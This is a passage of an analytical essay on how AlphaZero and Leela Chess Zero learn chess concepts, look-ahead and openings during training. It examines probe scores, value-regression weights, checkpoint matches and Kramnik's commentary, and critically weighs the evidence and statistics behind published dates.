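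The example they name is also difficult because the rule for computing it changes with the position. It counts a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its bishop, and it applies only when the side has exactly one bishop. (Chess players care about this because such pawns block the bishop.) A probe would have to count pawns on light squares in some positions, count pawns on dark squares in others, and ignore all pawns in the rest. A weighted sum can't switch between rules like that, so the network would have to compute this count itself and keep it. The game doesn't require it to, since it could judge a blocked bishop by the squares the bishop can reach.

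Other concepts, at the opposite extreme, have high scores at every checkpoint. Either a weighted sum of the input is enough to predict them, or their values vary too little to test the probe. In both cases, the scores can't show when AlphaZero learned the concept.

The bishop pair may be a late concept. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes the AlphaZero plots as showing it most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late blocks. McGrath and colleagues do not comment on its timing. Even if that description is right, the concept may not have started to emerge late, since a score can begin to rise at 32,000 steps and still peak at the end of the run.

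There is also reason to doubt that a late peak would mark a discovery. A side with two bishops nearly always has one on each colour, so recognising the pair is mostly a matter of counting to two. A probe could do this from the raw input by summing the bishop grid and setting a cut-off between one and two, but its weights are penalised. Even at the smaller of the two penalties the team tried for yes/no concepts, equal weights on all 64 squares would always add more to the penalty than they took off the error. A late peak could therefore mean that the network had gradually concentrated the count in fewer activations, as it seems to have done with the material difference.

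### Which concepts involve looking ahead?

Most of the concepts describe the current position. Whether a king is in check, for instance, depends only on where the pieces are. Whether a side can capture the enemy queen involves a possible move, but it can also be determined from the current position, by checking whether one of that side's pieces attacks the queen's square and can legally move there.

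The mate threat comes closest to requiring look-ahead, which means calculating the consequences of future moves. Finding such a threat by calculation requires trying the opponent's moves as if it were their turn and looking for a check that can't be answered by moving the king, blocking the check or capturing the checking piece.

Probes decode this concept accurately from the trained network, and their accuracy rises through the whole network instead of levelling off at block 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to look at least one move ahead, rather than leaving this entirely to the search. Training encourages this because the search soon stops favouring a move that allows mate, and training shifts the network's prior towards the search's choices.

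The evidence is suggestive, but a probe's accuracy doesn't show how the network arrives at the answer. Positions with a mate threat often share features, such as an enemy queen close to the king or a king trapped on its back rank. A network that had learned many of these patterns could support an accurate probe without representing any particular mating move. The steady rise in probe accuracy through 20 blocks is consistent with both a calculation in several stages and a growing collection of patterns.

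Further evidence comes from 12 positions in which White could capture Black's queen and the probe for the total score predicted a much higher score for White than Stockfish gave. These were among the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) with the largest squared errors at block 10 of the final checkpoint. McGrath and colleagues say that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they examined and that they did not adjust the cut-off, so they did not go looking for a striking case.

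They explain the result by the way the two programs search. Unlike Stockfish, AlphaZero has no extra search to resolve pending captures. A simulation can stop after one queen has left the board and before the other side has recaptured, and the network then has to evaluate the position in between. (McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's simulations as running to a fixed depth. In fact the depth varies from one simulation to the next, but the argument needs only that a simulation can stop in the middle of an exchange.)

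The 12 positions demand very little look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues note in the preprint that White can often take the queen without any exchange, but in the journal article they describe the capture as part of an exchange sequence. In both descriptions the capture is White's next move, so the network would only have to discount a queen that is under attack. The analysis covers only the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show when in training any such look-ahead emerged.

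### Look-ahead in finished Leela networks

Researchers have since found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied one of Leela's networks, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Like AlphaZero's network, it keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Components called attention heads copy information between squares in amounts that depend on the position.

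The team needed positions that are hard to solve by pattern recognition alone. They started from 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker network did not. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. This is the third move, because the team counts each side's turn as a move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4.

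To test this, they made small alterations to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered puzzle. At layer 10, doing this to the landing square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 6.5 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, had a much weaker effect, equivalent on average to a fall from 50% to 37%.

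One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry the information back from the third move to the first. It has 4,096 links, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting the link between the landing squares of those two moves reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Cutting all the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

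Jenner and colleagues also fitted a probe that predicted the landing square of the third move in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters.

These results go further than the mate-threat plot because they concern a specific future move and show that disturbing the information about that move changes what the network plays. However, the team chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. They also traced only a single line of play and left open whether the network compares alternatives.

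Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far ahead the same network looks and whether it represents alternative lines. A probe predicted the landing square of the seventh move more accurately from Leela than from a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz suggests that seven moves is near the limit. The fifth move mattered to Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though barely in some. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if Leela had represented both.

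A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers. Choosing moves this way after 11 of the 15 layers gave an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of 1082, compared with 2268 for the full network. The late layers evidently contribute much to choosing a good move. This agrees with McGrath and colleagues' guess about the later blocks of AlphaZero, although Leela's layers are a different type.

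In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but no longer did so at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under otherwise similar selection rules. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar signs of look-ahead. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

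To find out what had changed, they used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, as the AlphaZero study had. For each legal move, they calculated how much the move would change a term such as king safety. They then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability it had at a given layer:

preference for a concept = Σ (probability of the move × change in the concept)

Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

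Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network care less about the opponent's threats, and Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The losses show that caution is useful in some positions even among puzzles, where the best move is aggressive unusually often. The experiment is good evidence that caution overrides look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles, but the researchers don't identify the mechanism.

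Their result means that a network might begin to represent a winning continuation during training before it begins to play it reliably. A probe for look-ahead would detect only the first of these changes.

None of this work gives either date for a chess network. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all tested finished networks. McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero's checkpoints but did not intervene on them, and although their plot for mate threats covers the whole training run, they do not name the step at which accuracy begins to rise. AlphaZero has no attention heads, so the test on those can't be run on it, but the test that swaps a square's activations could in principle, because AlphaZero's activations also correspond to squares. Outside researchers can't try the swap on the original checkpoints, since McGrath and colleagues say that sharing the network's weights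 would be technically infeasible.

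## When does AlphaZero's evaluation start to follow each concept?

A probe may decode a concept from one of AlphaZero's blocks even if the concept makes no difference to how the network rates the position. To find out which concepts are associated with the rating, McGrath and colleagues used a second method, value regression. They used a few concept scores to predict the output of the value head, the network's forecast of the game's result. They refitted the regression at each checkpoint and tracked each concept's weight over training.

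By this measure, material comes first. King safety, threats and mobility gain large weights only from about 32,000 training steps, when the probes for them also improve sharply. The exact dates depend on how large a weight must be to count, and McGrath and colleagues give different dates in the preprint and the journal article.

### Predicting the value head's output

The formula for the predicted value of a position is

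v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

where the c's are the concept scores, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It barely changes small numbers (tanh 0.1 is about 0.1) and flattens out for large ones (tanh 2 is 0.96 and tanh 3 is 0.995). The value head's own calculation ends with the same function, so the formula has the same range as the forecast it has to match. It also allows for the fact that an extra rook hardly changes the forecast when a side is already winning easily.

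The team fitted the weights by minimising the average absolute difference between v̂ and the value head's output over 100,000 positions. This L1 loss applies to the errors, unlike the L1 penalty in the probes, which applied to the weights. One miss of 1.0 counts as much as ten misses of 0.1, rather than a hundred as it would with squared errors. This limits the influence of unusual positions, such as those where a forced mate makes every other feature irrelevant. The team tested the fit on 30,000 further positions.

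The following invented example uses only two concepts, material and king safety. Scores are in standard deviations, so a material score of 1 means the side to move has a lead of typical size.

| Position | Material | King safety | Value head, early checkpoint | Value head, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

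At the early checkpoint, a weight of 0.2 for material and 0 for king safety fits all three positions, because tanh 0.2 is 0.20. The predictions for A and C are the same, although the king is less safe in C. By the later checkpoint, the best weights have risen to 0.5 for material and 0.2 for king safety, which give tanh(0.5 − 0.2), or 0.29, for position C. With weights of 0.5 for material and 0 for king safety, the formula would predict 0.46 for both A and C and 0 for B, with an average error of 0.12.

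The concept scores are the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the regression weights must come from the value head's outputs. The network could start storing king safety in a completely different way, and the weights would not change unless those outputs did. In this respect, value regression is easier to interpret than probing, where a change in the size of some activations can alter a probe's score.

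But it has its own scale problem. If a network becomes more confident and every sum inside the tanh doubles, every weight doubles too. So when several weights rise together, the network may only have become more confident. In the example, greater confidence could explain the whole rise in material's weight, but not the rise in king safety's weight, which started at zero and would stay there when doubled.

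### The value of the pieces

McGrath and colleagues first tried the method on the simplest concepts, the differences between the two sides in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They left out positions where all five differences were zero, because these give no information about piece values. Earlier DeepMind work on chess variants had estimated piece values in a similar way.

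They then divided each weight by the weight of a pawn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pawn has a weight of 0.2, a knight 0.6 and a rook 1.0, so the knight is worth three pawns and the rook five. If the network later became twice as confident, the weights would double but the piece values would stay the same. The division removes the scale problem, but it makes the earliest values unreliable, because when the pawn's weight is close to zero, a tiny change in it can double or halve the value of every other piece.

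After 128,000 steps, the piece values converge towards the 1-3-3-5-9 scale that beginners learn. This is one of the clearest cases of the program discovering human chess knowledge by itself. As with Stockfish's total score, the change comes soon after the learning rate was cut at 100,000 steps, which may have helped the values settle.

The match can only be approximate, partly because the sample includes positions in the middle of an exchange. In these positions, a side can be a knight down but about to recapture, and a good value head will rate the position as roughly level. Choosing positions with unequal piece counts makes such cases more common. They pull the weights towards zero, possibly in different proportions for different types of piece, in which case dividing by the pawn's weight won't cancel the effect. The conventional values are also rough averages, since a knight on a strong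 central square is worth more than one in a corner.

### Six Stockfish concepts

The second fit used six Stockfish terms at once: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The team divided each term by its standard deviation so that the weights would not depend on Stockfish's units. A larger weight therefore means that a difference of typical size in that concept goes with a larger change in the forecast.

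In the journal article, McGrath and colleagues report that no weight differs significantly from zero in the untrained network. The weights for material and space are the first to become significant, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility follow only after 8,000 steps and increase substantially only from 32,000 steps onward. Imbalance gets a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returns to about zero.

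Material can be important in the six-concept fit long before the piece values are right, because it enters the fit as a single number calculated with Stockfish's piece values. A network that rated a rook at seven pawns would still forecast good results for the side with more material, so its forecasts would correlate with Stockfish's material score and the score would get a substantial weight. The six-concept fit therefore shows when being ahead in material begins to matter. The piece-value fit is needed to tell when the relative values of the pieces become roughly conventional.

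The result for imbalance shows why a separate method was useful, since AlphaZero may not rely on every concept that probes can decode. Probes can decode imbalance from the early blocks but not from block 20, which supplies the value head. McGrath and colleagues take the two results as consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the evaluation. It could still play an indirect role if an early block uses it to compute something else. AlphaZero may also still value a pair of bishops, but by a different rule from Stockfish's.

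McGrath and colleagues point out that the weights for king safety, threats and mobility increase at the same time as the probe scores rise sharply. This agreement is useful, but the two methods are not fully independent. The value head computes its forecast from block 20, the last block, in only a few operations, so block 20 must hold most of what determines the forecast in an accessible form. Once the forecast varies with king safety, a probe on block 20 could recover a little of the king safety score from the forecast. The forecast mixes all the concepts together, so this can't explain an accurate probe, but some of the coincidence would occur even if only the evaluation had changed.

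### Two published sets of dates

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues give different dates for the same six concepts. They report that material contributes from 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Space comes late and its weight stays low, and imbalance has a small negative weight. The table compares the preprint's account with the journal article's.

| Concept | Preprint | Journal article: distinguishable from zero | Journal article: size of the weight |
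|---|---|---|---|
| Material | From 16k | At 2k | Importance largely learned between 10k and 30k |
| Space | Late and low | At 2k | – |
| King safety | From 32k | After 8k | Large increase only from 32k |
| Threats | From 32k | After 8k | Large increase only from 32k |
| Mobility | From 32k | After 8k | Large increase only from 32k, but also "progressively" between 10k and 30k |
| Imbalance | Small and negative | At 32k | Very small, soon back to about zero |

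Most of the differences arise because a weight can be detectable before it is large. A weight is detectable when its confidence interval excludes zero, and even a very small weight can be detectable if it is consistent from one fit to the next. Suppose mobility had a weight of 0.02 at 16,000 steps, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03, and a weight of 0.20 at 32,000 steps. Someone looking for any effect would date mobility to 16,000 steps, while someone looking for a noticeable change in the evaluation would date it to 32,000. The preprint's dates for king safety, threats and mobility match the second standard.

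Detectability also depends on the amount of evidence. Training more copies of AlphaZero would narrow the intervals and could push the first detectable date earlier, even though no network had learned anything sooner. The dates for large weights don't have this problem, and they are the better guide to AlphaZero's evaluation at a given stage. However, McGrath and colleagues set no threshold for "substantially", so a reader has to judge these dates from the curve.

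The intervals in the journal article come from three training runs with different random starting points (seeds) and three samples for each. Using several runs guards against a fluke in one, but samples from the same run describe networks with the same history, so the nine fits represent only three independent runs. If the intervals treat all nine as independent, they are too narrow. For the same spread of values, a 95% interval based on three independent results is about three times as wide as one based on nine. This difference matters little for the large increases at 32,000 steps, but it matters a good deal for a claim that some small weight is already real at 2,000.

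This matters most for space. In the journal article, space is among the first two concepts to become detectable, while in the preprint its weight rises late and stays low. Both can be right if space has a tiny but consistent weight at 2,000 steps and grows a little much later. Listing the concepts by when they first become detectable would then put space before king safety, which would give a misleading picture of what the network's evaluation depended on early in training.

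Material may also explain most of the early weight for space. Only safe squares count as space, and an opponent who has lost pieces attacks fewer squares, so a side that is ahead in material tends to score better on space too. The fit includes material separately, which should account for most of this effect. But if the network at 2,000 steps valued the pieces differently from Stockfish, the material score would match its valuation imperfectly, and the fit could attribute some of the difference to space.

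The journal article also gives inconsistent dates for mobility. In discussing openings, McGrath and colleagues write that the importance of material is largely learned between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and that the value head progressively incorporates mobility "in the same period". Earlier in the article, they put the substantial increase in mobility's weight at 32,000 steps and beyond. Both statements could be true if mobility's weight rose slowly from a barely detectable level before 30,000 steps and much faster afterwards, but most of its contribution would then have come after the period in question. This affects the article's argument that AlphaZero has a basic grasp of material and mobility before its choice of first moves changes. The dates support this order for material, but the large increase in mobility's weight overlaps with the change in openings.

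The date for material varies just as much. Its weight is detectable at 2,000 steps, the preprint gives 16,000, and most of the learning happens somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000. An article by ChessBase, the company whose database supplied the human games, includes comments from two of the researchers and describes a rapid jump in the importance of material at around 32,000 steps. These dates could all fit one curve that rises above zero early, becomes visible by 16,000 steps and climbs steeply until just past 30,000. The order of the concepts is more certain than any of the dates, because material comes before king safety, threats and mobility by both standards. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues add that such timings depend on the training settings, so the step counts can't be assumed to hold for a differently trained system.

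### Material late in training

In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the chess journalist Doggers writes that the preprint's chart of the six weights shows material's weight rising early in training, reaching a plateau, and then declining while mobility and king safety gain. ChessBase's description agrees. Greater confidence can't produce this pattern, since it would raise all the weights together, so the balance between the concepts must have changed.

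The decline is relative, and material remains central. McGrath and colleagues still call Stockfish's material score strongly indicative of the network's evaluation, and a side that is a queen up with no compensation is winning at any stage of training. The decline is in how much a typical material lead adds to the forecast when the other five scores are equal.

The most natural explanation is that AlphaZero began to give up material more readily for other advantages. Early in training, it would have rated a side with an extra pawn and an exposed king as better, and later it might have rated the same position as level. The invented position C above shows a small version of this effect, since the network's forecast rises much less for C than for A.

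Alternatively, AlphaZero's valuation of material may have diverged from Stockfish's, which could also explain why probes have trouble decoding Stockfish's material score from the later blocks. This divergence would lower material's weight in the value regression, because Stockfish's score would predict AlphaZero's evaluations less well. However, the average piece values at the end of training are close to the conventional ones, so any disagreement must lie mostly in how those values vary with the position.

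The weight could also have moved from one concept to another because the concepts are correlated. A side with more pieces usually has more mobility and makes more threats. When two concepts rise and fall together, quite different pairs of weights give almost the same predictions. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), and compare weights of 0.5 and 0.1 with weights of 0.3 and 0.3. Before the tanh, the weighted sums from either pair are typically about 0.59 from zero, but the two pairs' sums typically differ by only about 0.09. A slight change in the value head's outputs could therefore move the best fit from the first pair to the second, and a chart would show one concept's weight falling by 40% while the other's tripled. A lower correlation makes the two pairs easier to tell apart, and the 100,000 positions help determine the weights at any one checkpoint. Even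 so, a modest change in the network could still appear as a large exchange of weight.

Correlation might also explain the negative weight for imbalance in the preprint. If imbalance tends to rise with material, a small negative weight could correct for a material weight that is a little too high. It would not have to mean that AlphaZero evaluates positions slightly lower when they have the combinations of pieces that Stockfish rewards.

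### From prediction to computation

Even a perfect fit would not show that the network calculates its forecast from these concepts. Any feature that helps a side win will correlate with a good predictor's forecasts, however the predictor works internally. For example, a network that had learned only a large collection of attacking patterns would still forecast worse results for a side with an exposed king, so value regression would give king safety a sizeable weight. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation.

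A concept's weight may also rise because AlphaZero has started to value something the fit leaves out. For example, the six terms don't include Stockfish's separate score for passed pawns. If AlphaZero began to value passed pawns at some checkpoint, and sides with passed pawns also tended to have more material or space, the weights for material or space would reflect part of that change.

The formula also adds up the six contributions with the same weights in every position. King safety matters less after the queens have come off, and a threat may be worth nothing when the opponent has a stronger one. Stockfish's formulas account for some of this. Where they don't, the weight is an average over positions in which the network may treat the concept very differently. The main text of the journal article gives no figure for how closely the formula matches the value head at each checkpoint. If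 the match worsened as AlphaZero's play grew subtler, the late weights would explain less of its evaluation than the early ones.

A more direct test would take pairs of positions that differ in only one of the six concepts and measure how much the value head's output differs between them at each checkpoint. Such pairs are hard to construct because moving a single piece usually changes several concepts, but large collections of games might contain enough near-matches. The test would not require access to the activations. It would show how AlphaZero's evaluation responds to an exposed king when material and mobility are the same, but not how the network produces that response.

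## Does AlphaZero's play change at the same time?

AlphaZero's opening moves change quickly between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. This period overlaps with the rise in the probe scores and value-regression weights for king safety, threats and mobility. McGrath and colleagues tracked the change through the network's prior in a few standard opening positions. They also played checkpoints against each other, and Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion on the team, described how the checkpoints' play differed.

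### The first moves

White has 20 possible first moves. The untrained network's prior gives each of them roughly 5%, and the probabilities stay about equal for the first 25,000 steps. Then the network begins to favour 1. e4 and 1. d4, as human players long have. These moves advance the pawn in front of the king or the queen by two squares. According to the journal article, the network adopts 1. e4 over a window of 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run, and both moves over a window of about 30,000.

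Black's replies to 1. e4 change in the same period. Black also has 20 possible moves, and four of them (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) lead to the openings that people have studied most. Together, these four start with 20% of the prior, the same share they would have if all 20 moves were equally likely. Their share grows to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

After 1. e4 e5, AlphaZero's prior first shifts quickly towards both 2. Nf3, which brings out a knight and attacks Black's pawn, and 2. d4, which offers a pawn exchange in the center. The probability of 2. d4 then falls almost as fast as it rose, and 2. Nf3 becomes the standard move. Most chess teachers would agree with this choice, because after 2. d4 exd4 3. Qxd4 Black can attack the queen while bringing out a knight.

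The prior over first moves stays flat until 25,000 steps, even though the network trains on the starting position more than on any other. By then the program had drawn about 102 million training positions. If its games averaged 200 plies, roughly half a million of those were the starting position. Training pulls the prior towards the search's visit shares, so a prior that is still flat after so many examples suggests that the search was spreading its visits almost evenly over the 20 moves. Noise in the search encourages some spreading, but the main reason is probably that the value head rated the resulting positions about equally, so 1. e4 could not stand out until those ratings began to differ.

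McGrath and colleagues hypothesise that the openings change when the network has the concepts it needs to recognise good lines, and they name material and mobility as directly relevant. Mobility could help distinguish between first moves. If White could move again at once, it would have 30 legal moves after 1. e4, 28 after 1. d4 and only 19 after 1. a3. Material alone can't distinguish between them, since no first move captures anything, but it would matter indirectly. An active bishop is little use to a player who gives away a knight a few moves later, so the choice of first move affects the result only once both sides have stopped losing pieces for nothing.

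A simpler explanation requires no chess concepts. Every game starts from the same position, so the network could learn as an isolated fact that 1. e4 does well there. At the average pace of the 2017 run, AlphaZero would have played about 1.6 million games by step 25,000. If it chose first moves evenly, it would have tried each one nearly 80,000 times, enough to detect quite small differences in results. Play would still have to improve first, because the first move hardly matters when both players constantly leave pieces undefended. The timing therefore fits both explanations. Chess960 starting positions, which AlphaZero never saw in training, could help distinguish between them. If the prior also began to favour moves that free the pieces in those positions at about the same step, the network could not be relying on memorised first moves.

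The changes up to 60,000 steps cover only the basics of opening play. Late in training, the prior shifts to a marked preference for 1. d4. McGrath and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the training games are quick and contain deliberate randomness. They also tracked play in the Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). In the run they plotted, the network adopted the reply 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, only after around 100,000 steps, and some other runs settled on a different move.

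These results concern the prior, but AlphaZero also arrived at human openings when it played with search. Silver and colleagues tracked the 12 most common human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, through the self-play games of the 2017 run. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played them frequently. It also won a 100-game match against Stockfish from each of these openings.

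### Entropy and human history

McGrath and colleagues summarise the first-move prior by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of a move, the sum runs over all the moves, and entropy is measured in bits. The entropy is 0 if one move is certain and log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if 20 moves are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely moves that would be just as hard to predict.

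| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's prior, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero's prior after one million steps, average over runs | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Recorded human games, 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with a wide range of opening moves and narrowed it during training, while human players started with a narrow range and widened it over time. Early players almost always opened with 1. e4. In the early 20th century, 1. d4 became slightly more popular, and less forcing moves such as 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 also became more common.

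McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear. It might reflect something fundamental about people and neural networks, or it might come from the data. The human records mostly contain the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history follows a single evolving strategy and includes its games as a beginner.

The second possibility alone makes the comparison weak. Nobody recorded the games of the first people to try the rules, so the human record starts after any early narrowing. The figures also combine variety within each player's choices with differences between players. If half of all players always opened 1. e4 and the other half always opened 1. d4, the entropy of their first moves would be 1 bit, although each player's own entropy would be 0. The rise from 0.33 to 1.87 bits could therefore mean that there were more groups of players with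 different preferences, without any one player having considered more options.

The human figures count moves people played, while AlphaZero's come from a prior trained on noisy searches. The noise keeps some probability on moves the program would rarely play in a serious game, so 2.86 bits doesn't show that the finished network rates more first moves as good than a grandmaster does.

Nenad Tomašev, a member of the team, told Doggers that he wanted to know whether chess theory has a natural progression. He found both similarities to and differences from the human record and did not regard the question as settled. Retraining AlphaZero many times can show how much its path varies, but nobody can rerun human history to see whether players would develop the same ideas in the same order.

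### Kramnik's reading of the games

To examine AlphaZero's play beyond the opening, the team took four checkpoints from a single run and played each one against the next, with 100 games planned per pairing. Kramnik studied the games before seeing the paper's other results.

The table gives the published scores from the later checkpoint's side. The rating gap is calculated from the score s with the usual Elo formula, 400 log₁₀(s/(1 − s)), with a draw counted as half a point.

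| Pairing | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Elo gap | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k against 16k | 100, 0, 0 | 100% | No finite value | Grasp of material |
| 64k against 32k | 79, 20, 1 | 89% | 363 | King safety in imbalanced positions |
| 128k against 64k | 52, 20, 8 | 77.5% | 215 | Judging which attacks succeed |

The last result adds up to 80 games instead of 100, so at least one of its numbers is wrong or 20 games are missing. If the missing games were wins, the gap would be 263 points, and if they were draws, 164. The later checkpoint is clearly stronger either way. The team's separate test from chosen openings, described below, gave gaps of 152 and 123 points for the same two checkpoints, which are closer to the figure for draws. But those games began from different positions, so this is only a hint.

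The gap between 16k and 32k steps was probably more than 600 points, because even a player with a 97% chance of winning each game would win 100 in a row only about one time in 20. The later gaps are smaller, even though each interval is twice as long as the one before. AlphaZero therefore improved fastest between 16k and 32k steps, the first of the three intervals.

In Kramnik's view, the 16k checkpoint judged material only crudely. It misjudged complex positions, entered unfavourable exchanges and lost because it ended up with fewer pieces. The 32k checkpoint judged material well and exploited these mistakes.

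The 32k checkpoint's weakness was attack and defence. It underestimated the 64k checkpoint's attacks, including sacrifices whose benefits appeared only in the long term, and overestimated its own attacks, which left it in losing positions. Kramnik added that the 64k checkpoint seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

By 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would work than it had been at 64,000. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice from the 64,000-step version, defended well, kept the extra material and won. Kramnik saw less difference between the two versions in positional play and endgames.

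Kramnik's account agrees well with the value regression, in which material comes first and king safety gains substantial weight from 32,000 steps onward. The agreement is stronger evidence because Kramnik had not seen those results and could not have adjusted his account to fit them. McGrath and colleagues claim that his account also supports their mobility result, since they describe king safety, attack and defence together as issues around mobility. But Stockfish scores mobility and king safety separately, and Kramnik names only king safety in his published comments.

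His reading is still one person's judgement, and he is a co-author. He had already worked with three of his DeepMind co-authors on *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which used AlphaZero to try out new chess rules. He did not know the charts, but he could see who won each game, and someone who knows the winner can nearly always find a reason. Material is an especially easy reason to find, because the weaker side in a lopsided game usually loses pieces whatever its underlying weakness. A stronger test would ask several grandmasters to name each side's main weakness in unlabelled games. If they independently named material for 16k and king safety for 32k, one expert's expectations could not explain the pattern.

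### Tactical and positional openings

According to Doggers, Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero acquires tactical skill before positional skill. Tactics are short forcing sequences of checks, captures and threats, while positional play concerns slower advantages such as a better pawn structure. The team tested this with two sets of openings. The tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, which tend to lead to sharp attacks. The positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined, which usually lead to quieter games. The preprint gives the following gains in Elo points, with 1,000 games for each set.

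| Interval | Tactical openings | Positional openings |
|---|---|---|
| 32k to 64k | 365 | 343 |
| 64k to 128k | 152 | 123 |

The researchers call this circumstantial evidence and say that the order in which the skills develop needs more study. They are right to be cautious, since an opening makes one kind of game more likely but doesn't isolate a skill. A single tactical mistake can decide a quiet Berlin, and a player in a King's Indian also has to judge pawn structures.

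The differences are also small. Gains of 365 and 343 points correspond to scores of 89.1% and 87.8%, and with 1,000 games on each side, chance could easily produce that gap. Gains of 152 and 123 points correspond to scores of 70.6% and 67.0%. This gap is about 1.7 times its standard error if no games were drawn, and somewhat more if some were. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second gap but still a possible one, even if the games are independent.

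The 1,000 games in the tactical-positional test may be so similar that they provide much less information than their number suggests. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* describes the program as approximately deterministic when the search settings are fixed, so two games from the same opening can follow much the same course unless someone adds randomness. For that study, the team varied the first 20 plies of each game.

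Draws could also produce a difference like this without any difference in skill. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the Elo scale. If the positional openings led to more draws, the same improvement would appear as a smaller Elo gain in those openings.

The pattern only partly supports Kramnik's impression. If tactical skill came first and positional skill caught up, we would expect a larger gain in the positional openings at some later stage. But the gain is larger in the tactical openings in both intervals, and the test ends at 128,000 steps. At most, the pattern suggests that AlphaZero was improving slightly more in tactical games up to that point.

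### Comparing the dates

The table sets the changes in play beside those in the network's activations and evaluation.

| Training steps | Probes | Value regression | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16k | Most scores low | Small weights for material and space from 2k | First moves about equally likely; 16k loses every game to 32k |
| 16k to 32k | Total score starts to rise; king safety, mobility and threats rise sharply at about 32k | Most of the importance of material in place by 30k | Openings start to change at about 25k |
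| 32k to 64k | Total score above 0.75 in later blocks by 64k | Large increases for king safety, threats and mobility | Standard first moves and replies adopted by about 60k; king safety improves |
| 64k to 128k | Total score levels off | Piece values approach the conventional scale | Better judgement of attacks; the Berlin adopted in one run |

McGrath and colleagues infer from these results that the network learns piece value first, then quickly learns basic opening knowledge, and then refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps. What it learns first must be only a rough sense that material matters, because the values of the individual pieces become conventional only after 128,000 steps.

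The timing is what one would expect if better evaluation led to better openings. If the standard openings had appeared at 5,000 steps, finding them could not have required an accurate evaluation of mobility, and if they had appeared at 500,000, the rise in the concept scores would have had little to do with them. But the timing is too coarse to show whether the evaluation or the openings changed first. The openings start to change at about 25,000 steps, and a rise in probe scores "at about 32k" could have begun at any point after 16,000.

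A common cause would also make AlphaZero's concepts and play change at the same time. The policy head and the value head both take their input from block 20, so any general improvement in the blocks can change the prior, the evaluation and the probe scores together. The two heads also learn from the same self-play games. Mobility might then become decodable just as 1. e4 becomes popular, even if the network never used mobility to choose a first move. The size of the change in the openings doesn't help identify the cause either, because a small shift in the network's raw move scores can produce a large shift in probability.

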